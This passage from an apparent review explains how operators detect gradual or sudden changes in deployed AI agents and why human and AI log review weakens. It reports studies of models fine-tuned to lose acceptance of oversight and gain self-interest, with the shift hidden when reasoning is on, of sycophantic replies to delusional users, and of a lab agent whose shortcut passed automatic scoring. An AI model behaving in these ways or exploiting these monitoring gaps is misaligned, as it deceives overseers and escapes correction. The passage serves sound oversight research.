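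They suggest that people try to keep what they can monitor constant. Without feedback, people can monitor only their own answers, so when they notice that they rarely say "blue" any more, they suspect that they have become too strict and say it more readily. With feedback, they can also see their errors. Most dots are now purple, so most of their errors are false alarms (purple dots called blue), and they respond by saying "blue" less often.

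A repeat with 48 people and shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded gave similar results, except that people who had just finished the round with feedback did not become looser in the round without it. They seemed to keep the strict criterion they had learned. Training with feedback might steady reviewers for a while, though in this experiment one round directly followed the other.

Neither experiment included a rise in the share of targets. By the same reasoning, if the share rose, feedback should make people more willing to call something a target, because misses would account for more of their errors.

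| | Problems become rarer | Problems become more common |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | Reviewers flag more borderline cases (colours, shapes, faces, ethics proposals) | Reviewers flag fewer borderline cases (colours only) |
| With feedback | Reviewers flag fewer borderline cases (colours, shapes, many search tasks) | Reviewers should flag more borderline cases (a prediction) |

Most log review resembles the row without feedback, since nobody knows the correct answer for a live log. If the prediction in the last cell is right, feedback would help most when behaviour is getting worse, because reviewers would flag more readily. But the feedback would have to come from planted logs with known answers, and Lyu and colleagues point out that the effects of such partial feedback are unknown.

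Planted problems also raise the share of problem logs in what reviewers see. If the shop adds 20 to a week's sample of 200 logs, that share rises from 2% to about 11%. The hit rate on the planted logs might then differ from the hit rate in a week without any. Planting the same proportion every week would keep this distortion fairly steady, so a change in the hit rate could still indicate a shift in reviewers' standards.

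### How general is the effect?

Specialists may react differently from students. Lyu and colleagues describe a study in which fingerprint examiners became stricter when matches were rare and they received feedback. Without feedback, their standard did not change. This is encouraging for trained log reviewers, though fingerprint examiners have a more established method than reviewers of agent logs do.

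A replication on a more subjective judgement gave an unclear result. In 2022, Devine and colleagues reported that 419 young women became more likely to call medium-sized bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common in a series of pictures. Clearer Thinking, which replicates psychology papers, repeated the experiment with 201 women in 2024 and found no significant effect. The statistic measuring the shift was 0.53 (95% interval −0.38 to 1.43), compared with 3.85 in the original.

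The replicators do not count this as strong evidence against the effect. They think their sample was too small because the design seldom showed the ambiguous bodies that women were most likely to judge differently. That explanation seems incomplete, because the original study had the same design and its interval, from 3.10 to 4.61, does not overlap with the replication's. A small sample makes an estimate less precise but doesn't by itself explain such a large drop.

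In 2025, Albrecht and Spektor questioned in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* whether the effect is universal in human judgement. They point to Devine's later study of young men, whose judgements shifted when muscular bodies became more common but not when thin ones did. If people responded only to how often they saw each kind of body, both changes should have shifted their judgements. Albrecht and Spektor suggest that social expectations may determine where the effect occurs.

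Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare. In a test with few items from that category, the network recognised only 61% of them. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that it had become biased towards the common category, the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found in people. However, the result may not show any shift, because the researchers assigned labels partly at random near the boundary. By that rule, about 40% of the items labelled as rare would lie on the common side of the boundary, and a network whose boundary had not moved would miss those too. The simulation also involved no new human data.

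Their argument from the human studies is stronger, and it implies that the effect is hard to predict in log review. Reviewers might become looser, stricter or neither, depending on their training, their feedback and the kind of judgement. An operator therefore has to measure its own reviewers rather than apply a standard prevalence adjustment to the flag rate. It could do this with anchor logs that include borderline cases. The shifts in these experiments mostly affected items between the extremes, so anchor logs with only blatant breaches and perfect sessions would miss similar shifts.

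### When an AI judge's standard moves

An AI judge that scores each log separately, with the same model and instructions, keeps no memory between logs, so neither fatigue nor the share of problems in a batch can shift its standard. Its verdict on the same log may vary from run to run, but its standard should stay the same until somebody changes the model or the instructions.

Those changes can be drastic, as Nesen and colleagues found when they gave their judging instructions to other models. The operator may not know that the model has changed if the provider replaces it under the same name. Donoghue and Sgammato note that the question of whether scoring is comparable also arises when one automated scoring engine replaces another, even if the new engine is a revised version of the old one.

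Edits to the judge's instructions may cause slower drift. If the shop adds a line each month to stop the judge flagging something trivial, after a year the judge may miss a whole class of problems. As with updates to the agent, the shop should compare each version of the instructions with the first as well as the previous one.

An anchor set works for judges as it does for people, and it is easier to use because the judge can rescore the whole set at every update. The shop should also run the old judge twice on the same logs to find out how many verdicts change by chance. The repeat run serves as the second rater in Donoghue and Sgammato's method. If 3% of verdicts differ between two runs of the old judge and 4% differ between the old judge and the new one, the update has probably made little difference overall, but the shop should still check whether the changes all go in one direction.

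A judge can also help check the human reviewers, but only if its standards don't shift with theirs. Suppose that in March, 20 logs in 1,000 contain a problem, and the reviewers and the judge each catch 16 of them without false alarms. Then only the judge flags at most four logs. By September, 40 logs in 1,000 contain a problem. The judge still catches 80% of them, or 32, but the reviewers now catch only 40%, or 16. At least 16 logs are now flagged by the judge alone, and anyone who reads them will find real problems that the reviewers missed.

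Suppose the shop had adjusted the judge's instructions every month until its verdicts matched the reviewers' latest labels. The judge would then pass whatever the reviewers had started to pass. In September it would flag the same 16 logs as they did and miss the same 24 problems. People normally validate a judge by its agreement with humans, so the adjustments would look like good practice, and the perfect agreement would give nobody a reason to look for the missed problems.

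The shop can keep the check independent by tuning the judge to the fixed labels of an anchor set and holding back some of those logs to test the result. It can also keep running the March version of the judge on a sample of current logs, though that version has the limits of any fixed baseline and is available only as long as the provider offers the model. The shop needs to have the old and new judges score the same logs for a period before the provider withdraws the model, because afterwards it can no longer compare the two standards on new kinds of request.

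## Measured changes in AI behaviour and the baselines used to find them

The furniture shop example assumes that the refund agent gets slightly worse every month, but real systems may change differently. When researchers repeatedly put the same questions to deployed language models, most of the clear changes they found were sudden, and there is less evidence for gradual change.

### Steps that can look gradual

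Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. GPT-4o's answers shifted on 2 October, when OpenAI replaced the May version of the model with the August one. Other shifts, on 3 and 24 September, have no known cause. The 3 September shift appeared in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day, so something in the study's set-up may have changed, although Cen and colleagues don't identify anything. The shifts were often slight. Before 3 September, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict the vote and didn't apologise. Afterwards, it apologised before declining. Comparing thousands of answers reveals this change, but a person reviewing logs would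 probably ignore it.

A more recent study, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), shows how a sudden change can be mistaken for a gradual one. For 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day through their ordinary chat interfaces. The chatbots scored 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5, with a confidence rating and a short comment for each. On 27 September, Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service, and the main visible sign was a renamed option. From that day, Mistral's comments on the presidents' actions were about three times as long, and its average confidence in those scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Average confidence was lower on every day after the switch than on any day before it.

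Vasilyev also plotted the average difference between two scores against the number of days between them. Mistral's curve rose steadily, from 0.67 points at one day apart to about 1.0 at 25 days. Most of the rise comes from the single step between days 14 and 15, though the curve looks like slow drift. It rises because days further apart are more likely to fall on either side of the step, as do 1 in 29 pairs one day apart, 7 in 23 pairs a week apart and 14 in 16 pairs two weeks apart. A review team that averages its comparisons this way could mistake one update for months of decline. Plotting the daily values in date order avoids the mistake.

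Two other changes in the same month were temporary. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data, and on those days it also wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less contested. On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave neutral judgements far more often. At its highest effort setting, 14.3% of its scores for the presidents' actions were zero, against 2.5% on the other days of that period. Its scores returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev does not know the cause. Because he found the five unusual days by looking at the data, a direct test of them is unreliable, but splitting the month at the release date also gave significant differences on 11 of 12 measures.

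If an operator had taken a fixed baseline from that week, the model's normal behaviour for the rest of the month would have looked like a change. Such an episode is less likely to distort a baseline that covers several weeks.

### Runs of updates, accumulated memory and changes in use

Several small updates, each a sudden change, can add up to a gradual one. Vasilyev describes a possible case, a 2026 study in which Nogueira and colleagues queried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. The models' political answers drifted slightly to the right, often when a new release appeared.

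Successive updates can change a behaviour in different directions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) applied the same test of political consistency to a series of OpenAI models. GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.1 52.1%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.2 by 14.2 points but was still 7.5 points below GPT-5, so a reviewer without a fixed baseline from GPT-5 would miss the overall decline. These were named releases with large differences between them, which makes change easier to detect than in a series of small, unannounced updates.

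Behaviour may also change while the model stays the same, as instructions and memories accumulate. The best evidence is *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 386 conversations between 110 people and a GPT-4.1 chatbot that kept a memory of earlier sessions. Participants talked to it weekly for four weeks. An AI judge labelled what each user message expressed and how the chatbot responded, and a statistical model estimated the probability of each type of response. The estimated probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week when users described inner distress, and by 6.5 points a week when they described distress about outside events. In simple counts of the responses, only the decline for outside events was statistically significant.

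A log reviewer could easily miss this kind of change, because a sympathetic reply without a question looks normal. But the analysis had no comparison group without memory, so it can't establish that memory caused the decline. Users may also have disclosed more as the weeks went by. And an average over 110 people can fall smoothly even if each person's chatbot changed abruptly at a different time.

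Documented cases in which a change in use alone altered a system's measured behaviour are harder to find. Chu and colleagues checked for a change in use and found that the mix of distressed and other messages had stayed about the same. The doubling of late requests at the furniture shop shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it happens.

### One model name, two months apart

In an early study of this kind, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, they reported large changes on several tasks. They also queried the same version again and found that its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. Without such a figure, nobody can tell how much of the difference between versions is due to chance.

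Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested gpt-5-chat-latest, a model name that OpenAI can point at a new version without notice. In the benchmark they used, a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns, and GPT-5 graded the replies. Positive behaviour included disagreeing with the user and suggesting outside help, while negative behaviour included flattery and treating a delusion as true. The benchmark's developer had run it in mid-August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 of the same opening prompts in early October. Negative behaviour was about ten times as common as positive behaviour in August, and the ratio had roughly reversed by October.

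The same comparison on the model name for ChatGPT-4o showed results that stayed about level. This makes it less likely that a change in the simulated user or the grading caused the reversal. The sample is small, though, and tests on two dates can't show whether the behaviour changed overnight or over several weeks, so an operator would have to test more often to find out.

### How much an unchanged model varies

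A fair comparison has to allow for differences that appear when nothing has changed. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent two small models the same prompts 20 or 30 times each. She set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero, so in principle each prompt should have produced the same answer every time. But the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With slightly reworded prompts, the figures rose to 0.57 and 0.27. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every answer was different.

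A figure of 0.24 means about seven distinct answers in 30 runs. Those could be one usual answer and six rare exceptions, or seven equally common answers, so the figure doesn't show how often a repeat differs, although Nicholson suggests it means a quarter of the time. The measure also counts any difference in wording, so an agent that refused a late refund in 30 different ways would look completely unstable even though its decision never changed. The study is also weak evidence because it describes the Llama model inconsistently and because Nicholson, its only author, had not yet posted the data.

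Vasilyev's scores come closer to measuring decisions. When a Claude or Gemini configuration received an identical prompt twice on the same day, its two scores for a president's action differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average. From one day to the next, the difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger, most likely because the items came in a new order each day. Increasing the gap from one day to 25 added only another 0.06 to 0.14 points. For these models, most of the difference between an answer from the start of the month and one from the end would have appeared within a day. An operator who repeats a test only after a month can't see this, but could by asking each question at least twice on each occasion, with the items in more than one order.

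### Kaplan's calibrated test

Kaplan's preprint, dated October 2026, applies the same principle more systematically. He compares a behavioural test to a laboratory scale, which technicians check against itself and against known weights before they trust it. His tests cover three traits. The first, for self-interest, checks whether the model turns down access or resources that its task doesn't need. The second checks whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and the third whether it refuses harmful requests. The first two have 30 questions each, in six wordings, and the third has 35 single questions. Another model, the AI judge, labels each answer as aligned (the intended behaviour) or not.

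The first step is to compare a model with itself. Each model version or setting answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. Over 40 such pairs, the self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40, as expected by chance. The furniture shop could make a similar comparison between two random halves of one week's logs.

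To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change behaviour whatever the content. After training on correct answers, the rate at which Llama, one of the two models, refused harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. If Kaplan had compared the harmful versions with the original model, he would have attributed that drop to the harmful answers too.

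He then separated the judge's noise from the model's. When the judge labelled the same 600 answers again, 98.5% of the labels matched. In comparisons of self-interest scores, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and the model's randomness accounted for most of the rest. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge.

This calculation accounts for the judge's inconsistency but not its consistent errors. Those errors only partly cancel out when the same judge scores both versions, although Kaplan argues that they do cancel out. The labels for medical advice identified 77% of answers known to be harmful and never flagged a correct one. At these rates, a true rise of 10 points in harmful advice would appear as 7.7 points, just as a reviewer's misses shrink the apparent rise in late refunds. The errors could also change if the new version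 writes in a style that is harder for the judge to classify.

The last step is to state the smallest shift the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors of the difference (1.96 + 0.84, as in the earlier sample-size formula). The table gives examples for self-interest, from comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no drift.

| Model tested | Aligned answers, roughly | Smallest detectable shift, in points |
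|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 95% | 2.5 to 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning switched off | 85% | 6.5 to 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 8.3 to 10.8 |

For the 35 harmful requests, the smallest shifts the test could detect were 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions. Adding new wordings of the same question helps less, because the answers are related.

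Kaplan uses the same approach for results that show no change, and reports how large a shift could have gone undetected. For example, he detected no difference in self-interest between two versions of Qwen and concluded that any difference was probably within 3 points. In a similar comparison for Llama, a difference of almost 9 points could have gone undetected. Without these estimates, both results would have been reported as "no significant change".

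### Changes that a single score misses

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader test of seven traits on Qwen. Training on harmful advice lowered the overall share of aligned answers by 2.6 points, with an interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4, so anyone monitoring only that score would have found no clear change. But the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points and the score for accepting oversight fell by about 16, although the second result was borderline.

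If two of seven equally weighted traits fall by 18 and 16 points and the rest stay the same, the average falls by just under 5 points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance in that run. Small improvements in the other traits would make the drop even smaller.

When seven noisy changes are measured separately, the largest tends to be an overestimate, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the two traits that had changed. Self-interest fell by 12 points on the new questions, compared with 18 on the original ones, and the change in accepting oversight was no longer clear. A review team that notices a jump in one category of flags should likewise check it on fresh logs before concluding that the agent has changed.

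A reviewer who only counts how often a behaviour occurs per conversation can also miss differences in when it occurs. In the chat interface, Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often. ChatGPT-4o suggested it mostly near the beginning, with a peak at the fourth turn, while ChatGPT-5 suggested it increasingly towards the end, after the user's delusions had had time to build.

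### Internal activations as a baseline

Operators with access to a model's internal workings can use a baseline that doesn't depend on its answers. As a model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Two related methods, persona vectors and trait-space monitoring, look for a direction in these numbers that separates responses showing a trait, such as power-seeking, from responses that don't. The operator then runs a fixed set of N prompts through the model before and after a change. With v as the direction (a vector of length one) and a(xᵢ) as the activations for prompt i, the shift is

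shift = (1/N) Σᵢ v · [a_after(xᵢ) − a_before(xᵢ)]

A positive result means the activations have moved towards the trait. According to Kaplan, trait-space monitoring distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly when its developers tested it on three kinds of training data that they had not used to build it.

Kaplan used their code on his own models and found that the readings were sensitive but not specific. When he trained Qwen only on correct medical advice, its power-seeking reading shifted even though its behaviour was no less aligned. Harmful advice shifted the reading further, but only by about half as much. An internal shift is therefore a sign that the model has changed, but the operator needs to compare the model with a matched, harmless version to judge whether the change is bad. Repeating the same training from a different random start also changed some readings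 by about 20% of the full shift.

Most companies that use a model through a provider can't apply these methods because they have no access to its activations. Even an operator with access can't reuse the baseline for a different model, and would have to find the internal directions again.

### Answers that stayed the same while the model changed

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned versions with this reasoning on and off. The first three rows of the table show the percentage-point change in aligned answers on self-interest, compared with the version trained only on correct advice. The last row shows the internal power-seeking reading as a percentage of its shift in the fully harmful version.

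| Harmful share of training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | not trained | not trained | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen, internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers did not detectably change until 90% of the training data was harmful. The internal reading had been changing since 25%, and with reasoning off, the answers shifted along with it. At 75%, the model looked unchanged with reasoning on but gave 30 points fewer aligned answers with reasoning off.

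A small amount of reasoning was enough to hide most of the shift. In a separate experiment at 75%, the drop was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after up to 256 tokens of it (a token is a word or part of a word). Kaplan offers three possible explanations. First, the harmful examples contained no reasoning, so the training may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Second, reasoning may give the original safety training a chance to take effect. Third, reasoning pushes every version close to 100% aligned, which leaves little room for differences, but this ceiling can't account for a gap of 30 points.

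In this experiment, a log reviewer would not have found the problem in the written reasoning. At 75% harmful, the judge rated the reasoning as aligned about 95% of the time, the same as the answers, and fewer than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. This check was rough, because Kaplan had validated the judge only on answers.

It is debatable whether the hidden shift counts as a change in behaviour for a system that always runs with reasoning on, because its users would receive the same answers as before. But if the operator later shortens the reasoning to save money, behaviour could worsen abruptly without any change to the model. Operators should therefore record the reasoning setting with every baseline and, where the model allows it, also test with reasoning off.

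Kaplan also put 100 harmful exchanges into the conversation, written as if the original Qwen had given the answers. The model's self-interest score stayed within 1 point of its score with correct examples, and it gave no harmful medical answers, but it left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it ran out of space for reasoning. This is some evidence that bad examples accumulating in memory do not necessarily change behaviour. However, Kaplan ran this experiment only with reasoning on, so he could have missed the kind of shift that reasoning hid elsewhere.

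The study used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and it is unknown whether reasoning hides drift to the same extent in larger ones. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately and trained separately for each share of harmful data, so the table doesn't follow one model over time. He did not test provider updates. Most shares had only one training run, and with reasoning on, differences between servers could account for up to about 3 points. Kaplan, the only author, reviewed the test questions himself and checked the judge's labels with the help of an AI assistant. The method for stating the smallest detectable shift is standard statistics and doesn't depend on these results, but the 90% threshold could easily differ in another model.

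### When a baseline goes stale

A baseline is a fair comparison only while conditions stay similar. Suppose that in June the furniture shop gives its agent a tool for sending spare parts. Some customers who would have received a refund now get a new switch for their lamp, so the agent makes fewer refunds, including wrongful ones. The March baseline is now out of date, and comparing against it can hide a problem or create a false alarm.

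Suppose the shop keeps 300 late requests from March as a test set. Without the tool, the agent wrongly pays 30 of them. With the tool, it wrongly pays 24 in June and, after several updates, 30 in September. The September figure is the same as the original figure without the tool, but wrongful payments with the tool have risen by a quarter since June.

The shop could find this only because it ran the same requests with and without the tool in June, before any other change. This is a matched comparison, in which everything stays the same except the one thing under test. Kaplan used a model trained on correct advice for the same reason. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) applies the method across releases, by giving Grok 4.3 in July 2026 the same conversations that Grok 3 had received in February. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question,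 and the two releases differed in which users got an answer and what those answers said. Because the conversations were identical, a change in topics or users can't explain these differences, but the comparison doesn't show what xAI changed.

The baseline and the later measurement have to match even in details that may seem unimportant. In Vasilyev's study, reordering the questions was probably enough to change the scores. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o showed almost twice as much negative behaviour through the developer interface as on the chat website, although OpenAI presents the two as equivalent. A baseline recorded through one is therefore a poor reference for the other.

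The questions can also become outdated. Cen and colleagues separated questions whose answers should change during the election campaign from those whose answers should not. The shop could do the same. Whether the lamp is in stock depends on the day, but a refund request made 34 days after delivery should go to a supervisor for as long as the policy stays the same.

Live requests never match exactly, but a team can hold their mix constant. With wₖ as the share of requests of type k in March and pₖ as the current rate of wrongful refunds for that type, the adjusted rate is

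adjusted rate = Σₖ wₖ(March) × pₖ(now)

In the earlier example, the raw rate rose from 2% to 4% when the share of late requests doubled. The adjusted rate keeps March's share of one in five, so it stays at 0.2 × 10% = 2%. Chu and colleagues made this adjustment for the messages users sent to GPT-4.1. The share of replies with a follow-up question fell by 6.2 points overall and by 6.3 points with the mix of messages fixed at its first-week values, so the mix did not explain the decline. The adjustment can't correct for changes within a type of request, such as more persuasive stories from customers with late requests, or cover a type that didn't exist in March.

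For new types of request, the shop needs a new baseline. It can link this to the old one by running both versions of the agent on the same requests at the changeover, but each link adds error. If every comparison can detect a shift of about 3 points, as Kaplan's most precise ones could, and the errors are independent, the smallest total shift that a chain of nine links can detect is about 9 points. The shop can avoid this added error by keeping a core set of requests that never involve the new tools and comparing today's results on them directly with those from March.

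## How people review AI logs in practice

The measurements of model behaviour so far relied on fixed questions and automatic scoring. Many people who oversee an AI agent have neither. They look over what the agent has done and decide whether it seems right. Several publications from 2026 examine how this checking works and why it weakens, but none measured whether reviewers notice a slow change.

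### Checking a coding agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without examining it properly. The users said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, when the task didn't interest them and when the AI had been doing well. Some skipped the checks on purpose, while others realised only later that they hadn't checked, for instance when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Of these factors, past success matters most for gradual change, because a slow decline often starts after a long run of good work.

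The researchers then ran an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a fault that the automatic checks detected. In the other two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. One program, meant to total a member's charges, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

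They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| Step | Attempts that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 (two more were fixed by other routes) |

Most people who missed a defect had done some checking. In 23 of the 43 failed attempts, they only reran an existing example or asked the agent in general terms to check its own work. In another five, they had the evidence on the screen but didn't see what it meant. Participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed attempts.

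Halfway through the study, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, but their confidence barely changed. They did extra checks about as often as before. The improvement came from targeting those checks better and interpreting the results better, though practice may explain part of it. Seeing a failure also seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

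The experiment tested how well people check code, which differs from reading old logs because a log reader can't run the session again with different inputs. A third of the tasks also had a silent defect, while only one in 50 sessions at the furniture shop contains a late refund. But the lamp refund is much like a silent defect, since the customer was happy and nothing in the record was marked as a failure. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the result suggests choosing log reviewers for their knowledge of refunds rather than of AI.

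### Auditing finished runs in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory where a team tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. The team runs the agents on a prepared task and examines the outputs, logs and failures afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously. Passi and Singh call this post-hoc auditing.

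In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to calculate each fly's average speed with a small light on and with it off, then average those figures across the group. Its results fell within the permitted margin, so they would have passed automatic scoring. When the team reconstructed the steps, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the average.

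If an agent had used the right method in March and a shortcut in September, its score could have stayed the same. Only someone who read both logs and knew the laboratory's method would have found the change.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher used a simple plot as a quick test, because the left and right legs of a walking fly should alternate. The plot exposes gross mistakes, but it can still look plausible if the agent shifts every label by one video frame because it confused a programming language that counts from zero with one that counts from one. Quick checks like this help reviewers decide which logs need a closer look, but they can't replace it.

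Reading logs closely is slow because they are long. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that had to find the two US presidents born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, that takes half an hour to read, and 200 such logs would take 100 hours. A reviewer could ask the agent for a summary, but Passi and Singh warn that a model's explanation of its own steps is often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

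The report's cases show what an audit can find. The report includes no count of the faults that the laboratory's audits missed, so it doesn't give the share of faults that this kind of review catches.

### Warning signs of weakening review

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI agents erodes the skills and attention needed to oversee them. One of their remedies is to monitor the reviewers. They propose several signs that review is weakening, but theirs is a position paper and they did not test any of these signs.

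| Sign | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or doesn't grow as the agent's work becomes more complex | Indirect, from research on AI-assisted decisions |
| Reviewers disagree with the agent less and less often | Indirect, from research on alerts in medical software |
| Reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise | None; a new proposal |
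| The agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire | None; a new proposal |
| Reviewers miss errors that someone has planted | Measures misses directly |

Results from other kinds of review suggest caution with the first two. The English breast-screening readers sped up and recalled fewer women as a session went on, without a clear drop in detections. A manager watching speed and disagreement would have been alarmed, possibly without reason. In the coding experiment, people averaged 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the silent defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised it. This seems to support using review time, but people spent some of the extra minutes repairing the code.

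Counting requests for information has a similar weakness, because the count can stay nearly the same while performance improves. Participants in that experiment did extra checks in 92% of attempts in the first round and 91% in the second, while their success rate nearly doubled.

Review times could still reveal a problem that flag counts miss. In the earlier example, a falling hit rate hid the doubling of late refunds. If the hit rate fell because reviewers were reading faster, the shop would see shorter reviews with a steady approval rate, the pattern Mitchell and colleagues describe. They add that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever their employer measures. For example, a reviewer can leave a log open for three minutes without reading it.

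### Attention as a limited budget

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who approves or rejects an agent's actions before they take effect. A filter gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions go ahead and sends the rest to the reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

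If the reviewer's capacity, C, is 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls to half by the 50th review and to a fifth from the 65th onwards. Each harmless action sent for review leaves less attention for a dangerous one that may come later.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent, chosen to include many hard cases. By his own labels, 83 of them needed approval or should have been blocked.

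| Capacity C | Share of actions sent for review, at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Let through when everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending the reviewer everything was less safe than sending about two-thirds. Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that no people took part. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break, and the curve is much steeper than anything in the English mammography data. The table therefore can't be used to set a limit for a real team, but it is a good reason to measure one.

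The model works differently for stored logs, because reading a log afterwards doesn't decide whether the action goes ahead. By Turan's formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 who reads a random sample of 200 logs without a break catches about 48% of the problems. They find nearly twice as many problems as they would by stopping after 50 logs, but a true rate of 2% looks like 1%. If the shop lengthened its sessions in this way, the agent would appear to have halved its late refunds compared with the baseline, even if its true rate hadn't changed.

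### Paying people to look for rare errors

Reviewers may also check less because careful reading rarely finds a mistake. Knowledge at Wharton summarises research by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI system makes fewer mistakes, it costs more to motivate people to look for the remaining ones. An organisation might then reasonably delay deploying the AI, run it without oversight or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

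In the furniture shop, 2% of logs contain a problem, so a reviewer who approves everything unread is right about 98% of them. Suppose careful reading catches 80% of problems without false alarms, and takes effort the reviewer values at $1 per log. Careful reading then raises accuracy to 99.6%, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. If the shop pays reviewers for being right, it must pay at least $62.50 per correct judgement to make careful reading worth the effort. If the agent improves until 0.2% of logs contain a problem, the minimum payment rises to $625.

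Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that when payment rises in proportion to accuracy, the cost of maintaining a given level of effort grows at least as fast as one divided by the AI's error rate. Under more complicated payment rules that depend only on accuracy, the cost still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for each one caught. If 5% of the shop's logs contain a planted problem, a $25 bonus makes careful reading worthwhile, since 0.05 × 0.8 × $25 = $1. The expected cost stays at $1 per log however reliable the agent becomes. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted problems from real ones, so Yin and colleagues recommend using the AI's own past mistakes or artificial ones that resemble them.

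The shop could also pay only for breaches that a supervisor confirms. The bonus would have to be $62.50, but the shop would pay it so rarely that the expected cost would again be $1 per log. This avoids the paradox because the payment depends on finding an error rather than on being right. But reviewers' income would depend on how often the agent failed, and they might flag doubtful logs hoping for a bonus.

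The argument depends on people caring only about pay and effort, which doesn't seem true of the mammography readers. The paradox is more likely to apply to reviewers who see no consequences when they miss something.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

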